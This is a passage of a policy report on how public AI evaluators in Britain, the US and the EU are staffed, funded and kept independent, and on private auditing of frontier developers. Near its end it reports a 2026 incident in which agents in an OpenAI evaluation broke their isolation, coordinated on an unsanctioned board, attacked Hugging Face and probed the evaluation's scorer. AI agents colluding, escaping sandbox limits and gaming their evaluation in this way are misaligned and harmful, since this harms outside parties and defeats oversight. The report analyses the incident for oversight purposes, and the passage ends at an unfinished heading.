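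Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that some candidates for the EU's AI Office had taken other jobs while they waited. Applicants also need EU citizenship and two EU languages. There is pressure to balance nationalities too, although the Commission's call for a legal officer encouraged applications from 14 under-represented countries without reserving any posts for them. CAISI also hires only citizens, but it offered a research post in either Washington or San Francisco, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. The AI Office's contract posts are all in Brussels, but European AI researchers who stay in Europe tend to prefer London, Paris or Amsterdam.

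At least two of the AI Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025, according to Transformer's count from LinkedIn profiles. The profiles do not include their reasons, but AISI's higher pay scale and faster procedures probably helped. The AI Office's safety unit had also recruited one researcher from AISI and another from Google.

The Commission fills management posts differently, so contract pay and multiple-choice tests don't explain why the safety unit went 18 months without a permanent head. Petropoulos and Reddel feared that the Commission would fill the adviser's post from among its own officials, who were unlikely to include a suitable scientist. It chose someone with two decades of experience in digital policy to head the safety unit. The choice is defensible if he can rely on people with contributory expertise, but the Commission could have made it in 2024.

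The safety unit had more than 40 people by 2026, so the procedures slowed recruitment without stopping it.

### Forty posts, 28 working specialists

An agency loses capacity every time someone leaves, even if it eventually finds a good replacement. Suppose specialists stay for 24 months, a vacated post is empty for 6 months, and new staff need 3 months to become useful. Each post then goes through a cycle of 30 months, during 21 of which someone is doing useful work. With 40 posts, the agency has on average:

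40 × 21 ÷ 30 = 28 working specialists

If the agency filled each post in 2 months instead of 6, the cycle would last 26 months and the agency would have about 32 working specialists (40 × 21 ÷ 26).

| Length of stay | Post empty for | Productive share | Working specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6 months | 70% | 28 |
| 24 months | 2 months | 81% | 32 |
| 36 months | 6 months | 79% | 31 |
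| 36 months | 2 months | 87% | 35 |

Hiring four months faster has the same effect as creating six extra posts, or as persuading everyone to stay for 41 months instead of 24. The agency would have to pay about five more salaries at any given time, so a finance ministry that relies on vacancies to save money may object.

These losses also mean that the earlier estimates of how many testers an agency needs may be too low. The illustrative team of eight needs 240 person-weeks a year to test 20 models, which is the work of six productive testers. If each of its eight posts is productive 70% of the time, the team has the equivalent of 5.6 productive testers, or 224 person-weeks, and its backlog would keep growing.

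One advantage of fixed terms is that the agency knows from the start when a 24-month appointment will end, so it can begin looking for a replacement six months early. It can also keep a list of good candidates from the last round. CAISSI's advert, for example, allows managers to make further hires from the same applicants. But some people leave before their term ends, and security vetting can delay even a well-planned replacement. A biologist waiting for clearance could start on work that doesn't require it.

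### Small teams, short memories and specialists nobody listens to

Even with an average of 28, an agency can be left without a scarce skill. If it has two posts for biologists and each is productive 70% of the time, both will be productive 49% of the time, only one 42%, and neither 9%, which leaves about one month a year when nobody can judge a biological test. This assumes that the two biologists leave independently, which is optimistic because colleagues often follow each other to a new employer.

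Depending on a few people is also risky at senior levels. In October 2026 the White House was planning to take three senior officials from CAISSI, according to an unconfirmed report by The Information, relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. CAISSI had already lost a director that July after three months in the job, as Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. An agency can protect itself by having two people learn each critical task, although this leaves the second person less time for other work.

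Short tours also cause an agency to lose knowledge. If everyone stays exactly 24 months and departures are evenly spread, half the current staff arrived within the past year, and none were there for a test run three years ago. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wants talented people to come to CAISI for "tours of duty". Tours bring in people who have recently worked at the frontier, but the agency also needs staff who remember why it gave a test internet access and what it promised to change afterwards.

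A permanent core of staff would help. If 10 of the 40 posts went to people who stayed for eight years, the agency would have 30 working specialists instead of 28. The gain in institutional memory would matter more than the two extra specialists. The core staff would slowly lose touch with the newest methods, so they would need time for research or time at a university.

Good specialists do little for oversight if managers ignore them. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Managers at an AI agency could face similar pressure to overrule their specialists when a finding threatens a popular product or a trade agreement.

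The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a scientist equal rank with an official. Its 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*, describes the director and the chief research officer as joint leaders, with the research officer leading on science and the director on policy, national security and operations. This lets scientific advice reach the top, but the two leaders can deadlock, and the advert doesn't explain who would then decide. A simpler safeguard is to let any specialist attach a written disagreement to a recommendation, and to require whoever rejects the disagreement to give reasons. This would take little extra work and would also suit the EU AI Office.

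### Staff who leave for the companies they tested

The obvious next employers for an agency's frontier model testers are the companies that build the models. A tester who hopes to work for one of these companies may judge its models too leniently. If the tester moves there, the company gains an employee who knows the agency's private tests and can guess what the agency will look for next.

Research on other regulators gives mixed evidence on whether the prospect of a job in industry makes officials lenient. In 2015 deHaan, Kedia and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, and 284 of their civil cases. On the whole, lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the commission had enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to demonstrate their skill, but there was some evidence of the opposite among lawyers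 in Washington. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that those patents seemed to be of lower quality.

The difference may come from what future employers value. A law firm wants a formidable lawyer, while a company that applies for a patent benefits from a lenient examiner. AI testers face both incentives. Finding a weakness that nobody else has found shows employers a tester's skill, but softening a report's conclusions does the developer a favour. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a tester's future employer is also more likely to be one whose models they are testing now.

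Cooling-off rules, which restrict where former staff can work for a time, reduce the temptation but make the job less attractive. *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, examines a US rule that limits officials' contact with their former agency once their base salary passes a threshold. Salaries clustered just below the threshold, which suggests that some officials gave up pay to avoid the restriction. Someone who could earn a million dollars a year at an AI company would give up far more under a one-year ban.

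A ban could therefore do an agency more harm than good. If it deterred enough candidates to lengthen vacancies from 6 months to 9, the agency with 40 posts would have about 25 working specialists instead of 28. Most testers may not even have the bias that the ban is meant to prevent.

Narrower rules seem better. Anyone discussing a job with a developer should stop working on that developer's models at once, and staff who leave should not represent a new employer in dealings with their old agency for a year or two. People who join from a company should disclose any shares they still hold in it. CAISSI's technical staff already file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after.

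A full ban makes more sense for the few officials who sign orders or settle the wording of a report, and the agency can pay them while it lasts. The agency in the example loses 16 people a year. If 4 of them were under a six-month ban and each earned £105,000 a year, paying them during the ban would cost £210,000 a year. The agency could also use those months to replace the private tests they had seen.

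## Funding a public evaluator and keeping it independent

Special pay scales and permanent posts cost money, and most testing agencies get that money from a government that their findings may embarrass. An agency's budget limits how much it can test, and its funding terms affect whether it can safely publish results its funder dislikes.

### British and American budgets on the same basis

The figures quoted for AISI's budget cover different periods. Mint puts the annual budget at about £66 million. The often-quoted £240 million is a multi-year allocation from the government's 2025 spending review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The UK government's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set day-to-day budgets up to 2028-29 and capital budgets up to 2029-30. Spread evenly, £240 million is £80 million a year over three years or £60 million over four, so Mint's figure is plausible.

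In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI, but did not give the period the money covers. The two sums total £360 million, which covers several years.

The table converts pounds at the rate of $1 to £0.7472 in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

| Budget | Status | Per year |
|---|---|---|
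| AISI | Reported annual budget | £66 million ($88 million) |
| AISI with the extra £120 million | If the government spreads it over three years | £106 million ($142 million) |
| CAISSI | Fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| CAISSI under the House bill | Proposed for 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| CAISSI, in its sponsor's view | Amendment offered and withdrawn | $100 million |

AISI therefore has about nine times CAISI's annual budget. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts it at about eight times, which would fit an AISI budget of £240 million over four years. Comparing £360 million with $10 million gives a ratio of 48 to 1, but that sets several years of British money against one year of American money. With both budgets counted over the same three or four years, the ratio would be between 12 and 16 to 1.

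The two budgets also cover different things. AISI's work includes over £15 million of research grants. Even if it paid all of that out in one year, it would have £51 million left, nearly seven times CAISI's budget. The $10 million figure understates what the US spends, because CAISI can consult other scientists at its parent agency and other parts of the government have tested models for nuclear and security risks. Counting that spending probably wouldn't close the gap.

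If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, including pension and equipment (an invented figure), $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. CNA reports that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion of operating expenses last year. At that rate, Anthropic spends the equivalent of CAISSI's annual budget about every seven hours.

### The bill in Congress

CAISI received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop, so inflation has slowly reduced the budget's real value. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would double the budget on paper, and the House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026.

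The bill only authorises spending. An agency gets none of the money until Congress appropriates it in a separate law, and Congress often appropriates less than it has authorised.

The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said $20 million was too little and the centre would need closer to $100 million. He withdrew his amendment because nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment, and the committee's Republican chairman also wanted more than $20 million. Obernolte's $100 million figure is close to AISI's current budget, but like the staffing targets for the EU AI Office, it isn't based on a published count of the work.

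Roll Call reports that Obernolte is also working on a broader draft law that would cover both the centre's legal status and limits on state AI laws. Combining them could delay the provisions on legal status, which are popular, because states and many members of Congress have strong views about the limits.

### What happened to CAISSI in 2026

The centre had already changed direction once. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more work on foreign AI systems, as Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* reported.

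Collin Burns became director of CAISI in April 2026 and held the job for less than a week. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after learning that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him.

Also in April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science director Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre, according to a report by The Information that CNA summarised. Cairncross's office later asked companies to withhold new models from AISI.

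In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme in which federal agencies coordinate reports of software weaknesses. The White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but not the department's AI testing centre, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Fall resigned as the centre's director that month, and the administration didn't give a reason. Bennet reported that Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, also became the centre's acting director.

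The centre had been publishing assessments of Chinese models, including one of Kimi K3 that it wrote with AISI in July, but then it stopped. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

In September President Trump started calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and by mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. (The House bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.) The White House then planned to bring in three of its senior officials.

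On 8 November, Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The centre still had no permanent director and had not resumed publishing. At the end of that month its budget was still about $10 million, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

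### Does closeness to power help?

Critics of the new arrangement fear that officials will alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, says that treating model safety as a national security matter means decisions are made in secret, with less attention to privacy and consumer protection. Others told the Associated Press that working near the president could raise the centre's profile and perhaps its funding. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was a reason for the change.

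No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a CAISSI finding. The end of publication fits the critics' fear, but losing a director or moving to classified work could also lead a small staff to publish less.

So far there isn't much evidence of the benefits either. If The Information is right, White House officials had been helping to manage the centre for about three months when Gold Eagle left it out. The centre's budget hasn't grown, although Congress controls that and moves slowly. But CAISSI has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, so it may have influence that outsiders can't see.

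Britain shows that an evaluator can be close to government and also have public influence. In August 2025 AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser, and she divides her time between the two jobs, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). On 30 November 2026 AISI published a letter from its directors to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The directors warned that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

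The letter is good evidence that AISI's views reach the top of government, but weaker evidence that AISI is independent. It supported the international agreement Burnham was seeking, and he had asked AISI to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A harder test would be publishing a finding that embarrassed him, such as that a model his government had bought for public services was unsafe.

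### A ministry, a statute or a legislature

AISI and CAISSI are both units inside government departments, which makes them quick to set up and lets them share secrets with the rest of government. But a minister can redirect such a unit by making a speech. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed AISI at a conference in Munich. He said its work would not change, but also announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

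A government can also abolish the department that houses its evaluator. Computer Weekly reported that Burnham's new government planned to scrap AISI's department, although AISI's website still listed the institute there in late November. When newspapers reported in September that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI, the Cabinet Office, a different department, responded on AISI's behalf in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

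A statute can fix a body's name and duties, so ministers need the legislature's consent to change them. It can also require the body to publish. Britain has shown little interest in giving AISI legal powers. When a member of Parliament asked about such powers in July 2025, the government replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

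Protecting the director from dismissal is harder, especially in the United States. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. The ruling might not cover a director whose centre only tests models and publishes results, but a bill's drafters could not count on that.

An agency that reports to the legislature is the most independent of ministers. The head of Britain's National Audit Office, which checks how the government spends money, serves a single ten-year term, and only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can remove them. An AI evaluator set up this way could criticise the government's use of AI without needing anyone's permission.

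An evaluator controlled by the legislature would have fewer ways to act on what it found. In 1986 the US Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so an evaluator run by such an official could test and publish but could not order a company to do anything. It might also struggle to get secret intelligence from the executive, and companies would have less reason to give it early access.

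### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created its own expert agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972 to advise members on technical subjects. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. Over two decades, the office produced about 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

In 1995 a new Republican majority wanted to cut Congress's own spending, and the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year, was easy to cut. Critics said it was slow and duplicated other bodies' work, and some thought it favoured Democrats. Congress stopped funding it, and it closed that September.

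Congress never repealed the law that established the Office of Technology Assessment, but the office has no money or staff. Although the law and a balanced board protected the office from a hostile president, they did not protect it from Congress, which funded it.

The studies are still available, but the people who knew how to produce them moved to other jobs. Congress's audit agency, now the Government Accountability Office, piloted technology assessments from 2002 and created a dedicated science and technology team in 2019, 24 years after the closure. An AI evaluator would probably lose its expertise faster, because its staff can earn more elsewhere and its tests go out of date within months. AISI took almost three years to recruit its 100 technical staff, so the damage from one year without funding could take several years to repair.

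### Annual budgets and multi-year settlements

Congress funds CAISI one year at a time. If Congress misses the funding deadline, agencies that depend on annual funding may have to send staff home, as many did for 43 days in autumn 2025. An agency funded this way can hardly promise a specialist a four-year post, and a lapse in funding can interrupt the five months of work needed to build a cyber range.

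A funding settlement for three or four years makes it easier for the evaluator to sign contracts and train people. It also gives ministers fewer chances to punish the evaluator for an awkward finding, though they can still reopen the settlement.

The drawback of a fixed sum is that the workload can outgrow it. If releases increased by 20% a year and the budget stayed the same, the money for each model would fall by 42% in three years. Britain added its £120 million only 16 months after the 2025 review. The industry body techUK says in *Budget Bytes* that it had asked for more AISI funding. Companies may want a well-funded evaluator because they trust its results or because they prefer it to a regulator, and the request doesn't show which.

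A multi-year settlement could include a formula that raises the agency's budget when developers release more models, so the agency would not have to ask ministers for extra money every time it fell behind.

### Fees from the companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the best-known regulator that charges for its reviews. By the early 1990s, drug companies were waiting more than two years for many decisions. A 1992 law let the FDA charge them fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for most of its reviews. A company now pays over $4 million to submit a typical new drug, and the fee is the same whether or not the FDA approves it.

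The fees sped up the FDA's drug approvals. Congress's auditors found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 years to drugs the FDA later withdrew.

But the deadlines may have made some decisions worse. Also in 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. FDA researchers disputed their data. If the finding is right, reviewers probably missed problems because they were rushed, which could happen even if no drug company asked for leniency.

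The companies paying the fees also influenced what the FDA spent the money on. For the first ten years, the agency could use the fees to review new drugs but not to monitor drugs already on sale. The law expires every five years, and each time the FDA negotiates the next set of goals with the industry. Fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of its work on reviewing human drugs, so the agency can't easily end the negotiations without a deal.

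AI companies could afford to fund an evaluator through fees. Even if Anthropic alone paid the $100 million that Obernolte wants for CAISSI, its expenses would rise by less than 1%. But the FDA can charge fees because no company may sell a new drug without its approval. If an AI evaluator's tests were voluntary, charging for them would give companies another reason to refuse.

The AI industry also has fewer payers. If five companies each paid a fifth of the $100 million budget, together they could negotiate almost as one customer. They would want quick answers, and if the evaluator had a deadline but no money for spare capacity, a busy team would have to drop tests.

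A compulsory levy on all large developers would avoid some of these problems. Parliament could set the rate, the tax authority could collect the money, and the evaluator could spend it on testing before or after release. Another rule in the American drug law is worth copying. The FDA may spend its fees only if Congress keeps public funding above a minimum, which stops Congress from simply replacing public money with fees.

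Gifts are riskier than a levy because the company decides whether to continue them. OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million of model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, compared with £100 million from the Treasury. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also backed a research fund that AISI runs, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Neither gift pays for AISI to test models, and both may lead to good research. But an evaluator should publish what it receives from companies it tests, and be able to do its core work if they stop giving.

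### Signs of lost independence

Outsiders rarely see the moment when an official leans on an evaluator, but they can look for the results.

| Sign | What to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld findings | Models tested against reports published | The report would help attackers |
| Delayed findings | Dates of the test, the report to the developer and publication | The developer is still fixing a weakness |
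| Softened findings | The technical results against the summary, and another body's results for the same model | Reviewers corrected an exaggeration |
| A leader's sudden exit | The stated reason and the length of the vacancy | Illness or a better job |

Softening a report's findings is the hardest form of interference to detect because drafts are private. In 2003 White House officials edited the climate section of a US Environmental Protection Agency report so heavily that the agency's staff preferred to leave it out. The public learned why only because someone leaked an internal memo.

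A gap in publication is easier to spot. If an agency averages one report a month, published at random intervals, three months without a report would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. CAISSI published nothing from August to November, a gap long enough to justify the questions from Congress. Two directors had also left within about three months, one reportedly because of his former employer and the other without explanation.

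AISI doesn't pass every check either. By the time it had tested 22 models, it had published detailed evaluations of only two. Its founding director also left in 2025, though for a clearer reason, a promotion in its parent department. AISI confirmed his interim successor only after a journalist asked, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

An evaluator could make these checks more reliable by publishing the name of every model it tests and the test date within, say, 30 days of the test, even if the results have to stay secret. Its director could also have the right to publish findings after a short security review, without a minister's approval. If the evaluator then stopped publishing results, outsiders would know which ones were missing and whom to ask.

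## Using private evaluators and auditors

An agency without the money or staff to do all its own checking can leave some of it to private organisations. These organisations can pay specialists more than a government can, and the AI companies usually cover the cost. But a developer can often replace an auditor it dislikes, which a drug company cannot do with the FDA.

### Testing, auditing and investigating

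"Audit" has become a loose word for several services that need different evidence.

| Service | Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | Results and transcripts of test runs |
| Auditing safety practices | Does the company do what it claims, and is that enough? | Internal records, interviews, repeats of the company's own tests |
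| Investigating an incident | What happened, why, and what would prevent it? | Logs, messages and the people involved |

A good result from one service is weak evidence of what the others would find. A model may pass every test even though any manager at the company that developed it can release a new version without telling the safety team. An auditor might confirm that the company followed its testing procedure but not notice that the tests were too easy.

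*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. It warns that a narrow finding can be accurate but misleading. For example, a company may protect its public product well but store its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on a poorly defended system.

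### The case for private auditors

Outsiders can't check most safety claims from public information, and some of the details should stay secret. Companies that check their own work have a poor record in other industries. Brundage and colleagues conclude that independent experts should read the confidential material and publish findings that others can rely on, as financial auditors do. They doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise, staff or speed to do this.

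The proposal would still put the auditors under public oversight, through a body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. The AI body could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

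| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Hidden training runs, careful fraud, problems outside the samples | $1 million or more |
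| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and surprise visits | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor relies mostly on what the company tells it. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers are using. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2, in the near term, for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be practical by the middle of that year, and the higher levels in 2027 at the earliest, if large investments began soon.

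These costs are loose estimates, but the comparison would not change much even if they were several times too high or too low. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit costs 0.2% of revenue. The same audit would take a tenth of CAISI's entire $10 million budget, so a government would understandably prefer that developers pay.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research. These organisations could gain from more auditing, which is a reason to look closely at how much the proposal would add to public capacity.

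### The case for keeping the work public

Private auditors hire from the same small pool of specialists as governments. If an audit firm hires three biologists from AISI, they move from public testing to audits without adding to the country's total capacity. Capacity grows only if the firm trains new specialists or attracts some who would otherwise have worked for a developer.

A private auditor also can't order a company to withdraw a model, and it may not be allowed to see the classified intelligence that some weapons tests require. Brundage and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think government involvement is probably necessary at level 4, for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information.

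Competition can also push quality down. If customers only want a certificate, the auditor who does the least work can charge the lowest price. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Careful auditors have a commercial interest in such a market, but anyone who relies on their reports would also benefit.

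Public evaluators face pressure too. The White House reportedly removed one CAISI director because he had worked for Anthropic. A private auditor's report could at least give Congress a second opinion. A sensible division of labor would give private auditors work that others can repeat, such as checking records and rerunning a company's tests. Public officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, test for the dangers that require the most secrecy, and lead investigations of serious incidents.

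### What the laws and the accord of 2026 require

| | Who is covered | Who chooses and pays | Who receives what | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million a year | The developer | The public and the state receive a redacted report | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |
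| California SB 813 | Auditors who want a state designation | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The state receives a yearly account of the auditor's methods and funding | The state must write the rules by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells audits of AI controls needed to comply with California law | Usually the company under audit | The company under audit receives the report | 1 January 2029 |
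| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | Each company | A committee of the company's board receives reports | Signed 29 September 2026 |

Illinois requires independent audits of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York does. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, while Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives 1 January 2028, probably because different duties start in different years. Under the engrossed bill, an earlier text than the one the governor signed, large developers must register and pay a fee from 2027, and must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor from 2028.

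That bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The auditor's report covers compliance, internal controls, methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

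The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, so a developer that sets its danger thresholds too high can pass the audit and still take large risks. Officials may also not learn of the weaknesses they most need to know about, because the developer can redact trade secrets and security details before sending the report to the state. Cooley writes that the state receives the audit report but does not mention redactions, so the signed act may be stronger than the engrossed bill on this point.

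California's SB 813 creates a state designation for expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, but doesn't require anyone to hire one. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets the auditors accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fees don't depend on the result. A developer might volunteer for an audit because courts can consider it in a lawsuit over harm, though it doesn't settle the case. The law is weaker than the July version of the bill, which would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

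Under AB 1405, nobody may sell a covered audit in California from 2029 without registering, and the public can report misconduct to the registry. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not audit work they previously did for the company or negotiate for a job there during the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from working for the company for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature dropped that ban.

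Running the registry could be expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals CAISSI's whole budget. The state can recover its costs through registration fees, but 50 auditors splitting $5 million would each pay $100,000 a year, which might drive out small nonprofits.

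The White House accord has the least detailed rules. Each signatory promises to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), who would check whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the government appoints no common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the deal's loophole "giant" and asks who audits the auditors, which is a fair question even though her firm sells AI assessments.

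Anthropic has proposed stronger terms. Under the framework, as the California committee describes it, an independent evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report. The review would include any disagreement with the report's conclusions and a view on whether the redactions were justified. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the company freely. This would help with the redaction problem in Illinois, because readers would learn that something important was missing even if they couldn't see it.

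### The Gujarat experiment

None of these measures stops a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one. Suppose an auditor has a $1 million yearly contract, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points. The report would then cost the auditor an expected $300,000 in next year's revenue, even though the contract doesn't tie the fee to the result.

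The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The rules there required certain polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system, in which they picked and paid their own auditors. The other half had a new system:

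- The experiment assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

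The plants' average emissions also fell modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They presumably cleaned up because the regulator was now receiving reports it could act on.

Because plants were randomly assigned to the new system, this is strong evidence that the system caused the change. But the experiment introduced the reforms as a package, so it can't show whether assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally or re-checking their work would be effective alone. A government that copied only the ban on result-based fees would have little reason to expect the same improvement.

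The effect could be weaker in AI, where some findings are harder to re-check. A technician can measure the same chimney again and expect a similar number, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a safety team has enough influence. Re-checks would work best for test scores and records, and worst for judgements about culture or future risk.

There are also far fewer AI developers than factories. If inspectors re-check 20% of readings, an auditor who falsifies ten of them has an 89% chance of being caught (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but one who falsifies a single finding has only a 20% chance of being caught. Because there are so few AI audits, the public body should re-check part of every one.

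Random assignment would also be harder, because it requires a pool of auditors who can do the same work, and few firms can audit a frontier developer. A company might also object to an auditor who had just seen its rival's secrets. A regulator could instead choose an auditor from a short list of firms without conflicts of interest, and pay it from a levy on all large developers. This would keep the most useful feature of the Gujarat system, which is that the auditor doesn't need to please the company to get the next job.

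### METR and the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what an outside investigator can add. It took place from 11 to 13 July, during an OpenAI cyber evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR published an independent investigation on 26 August, the same day as reports from OpenAI and Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

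METR also examined the agents' motives, which a count of stolen files would not have revealed. The agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. A developer that thought they only wanted the answers might secure those and leave the scoring system exposed.

The investigation appeared 44 days after the attack ended, which is fairly quick for an inquiry into so many agents. But METR has no legal power to demand records or question witnesses, so an investigation like this depends on the developer's cooperation. METR also tests OpenAI's models, so it has an interest in keeping the company willing to work with it. Even if the report is unbiased, this is a weak arrangement for the next incident, when the developer may be less willing to help.

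In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, certifies aircraft, so investigators can criticise the certification without criticising their own agency. A public body investigating AI incidents could have the same legal separation. It could hire private evaluators such as METR for technical work, after checking that they hadn't tested or audited the system involved.

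### The Irregular incidents

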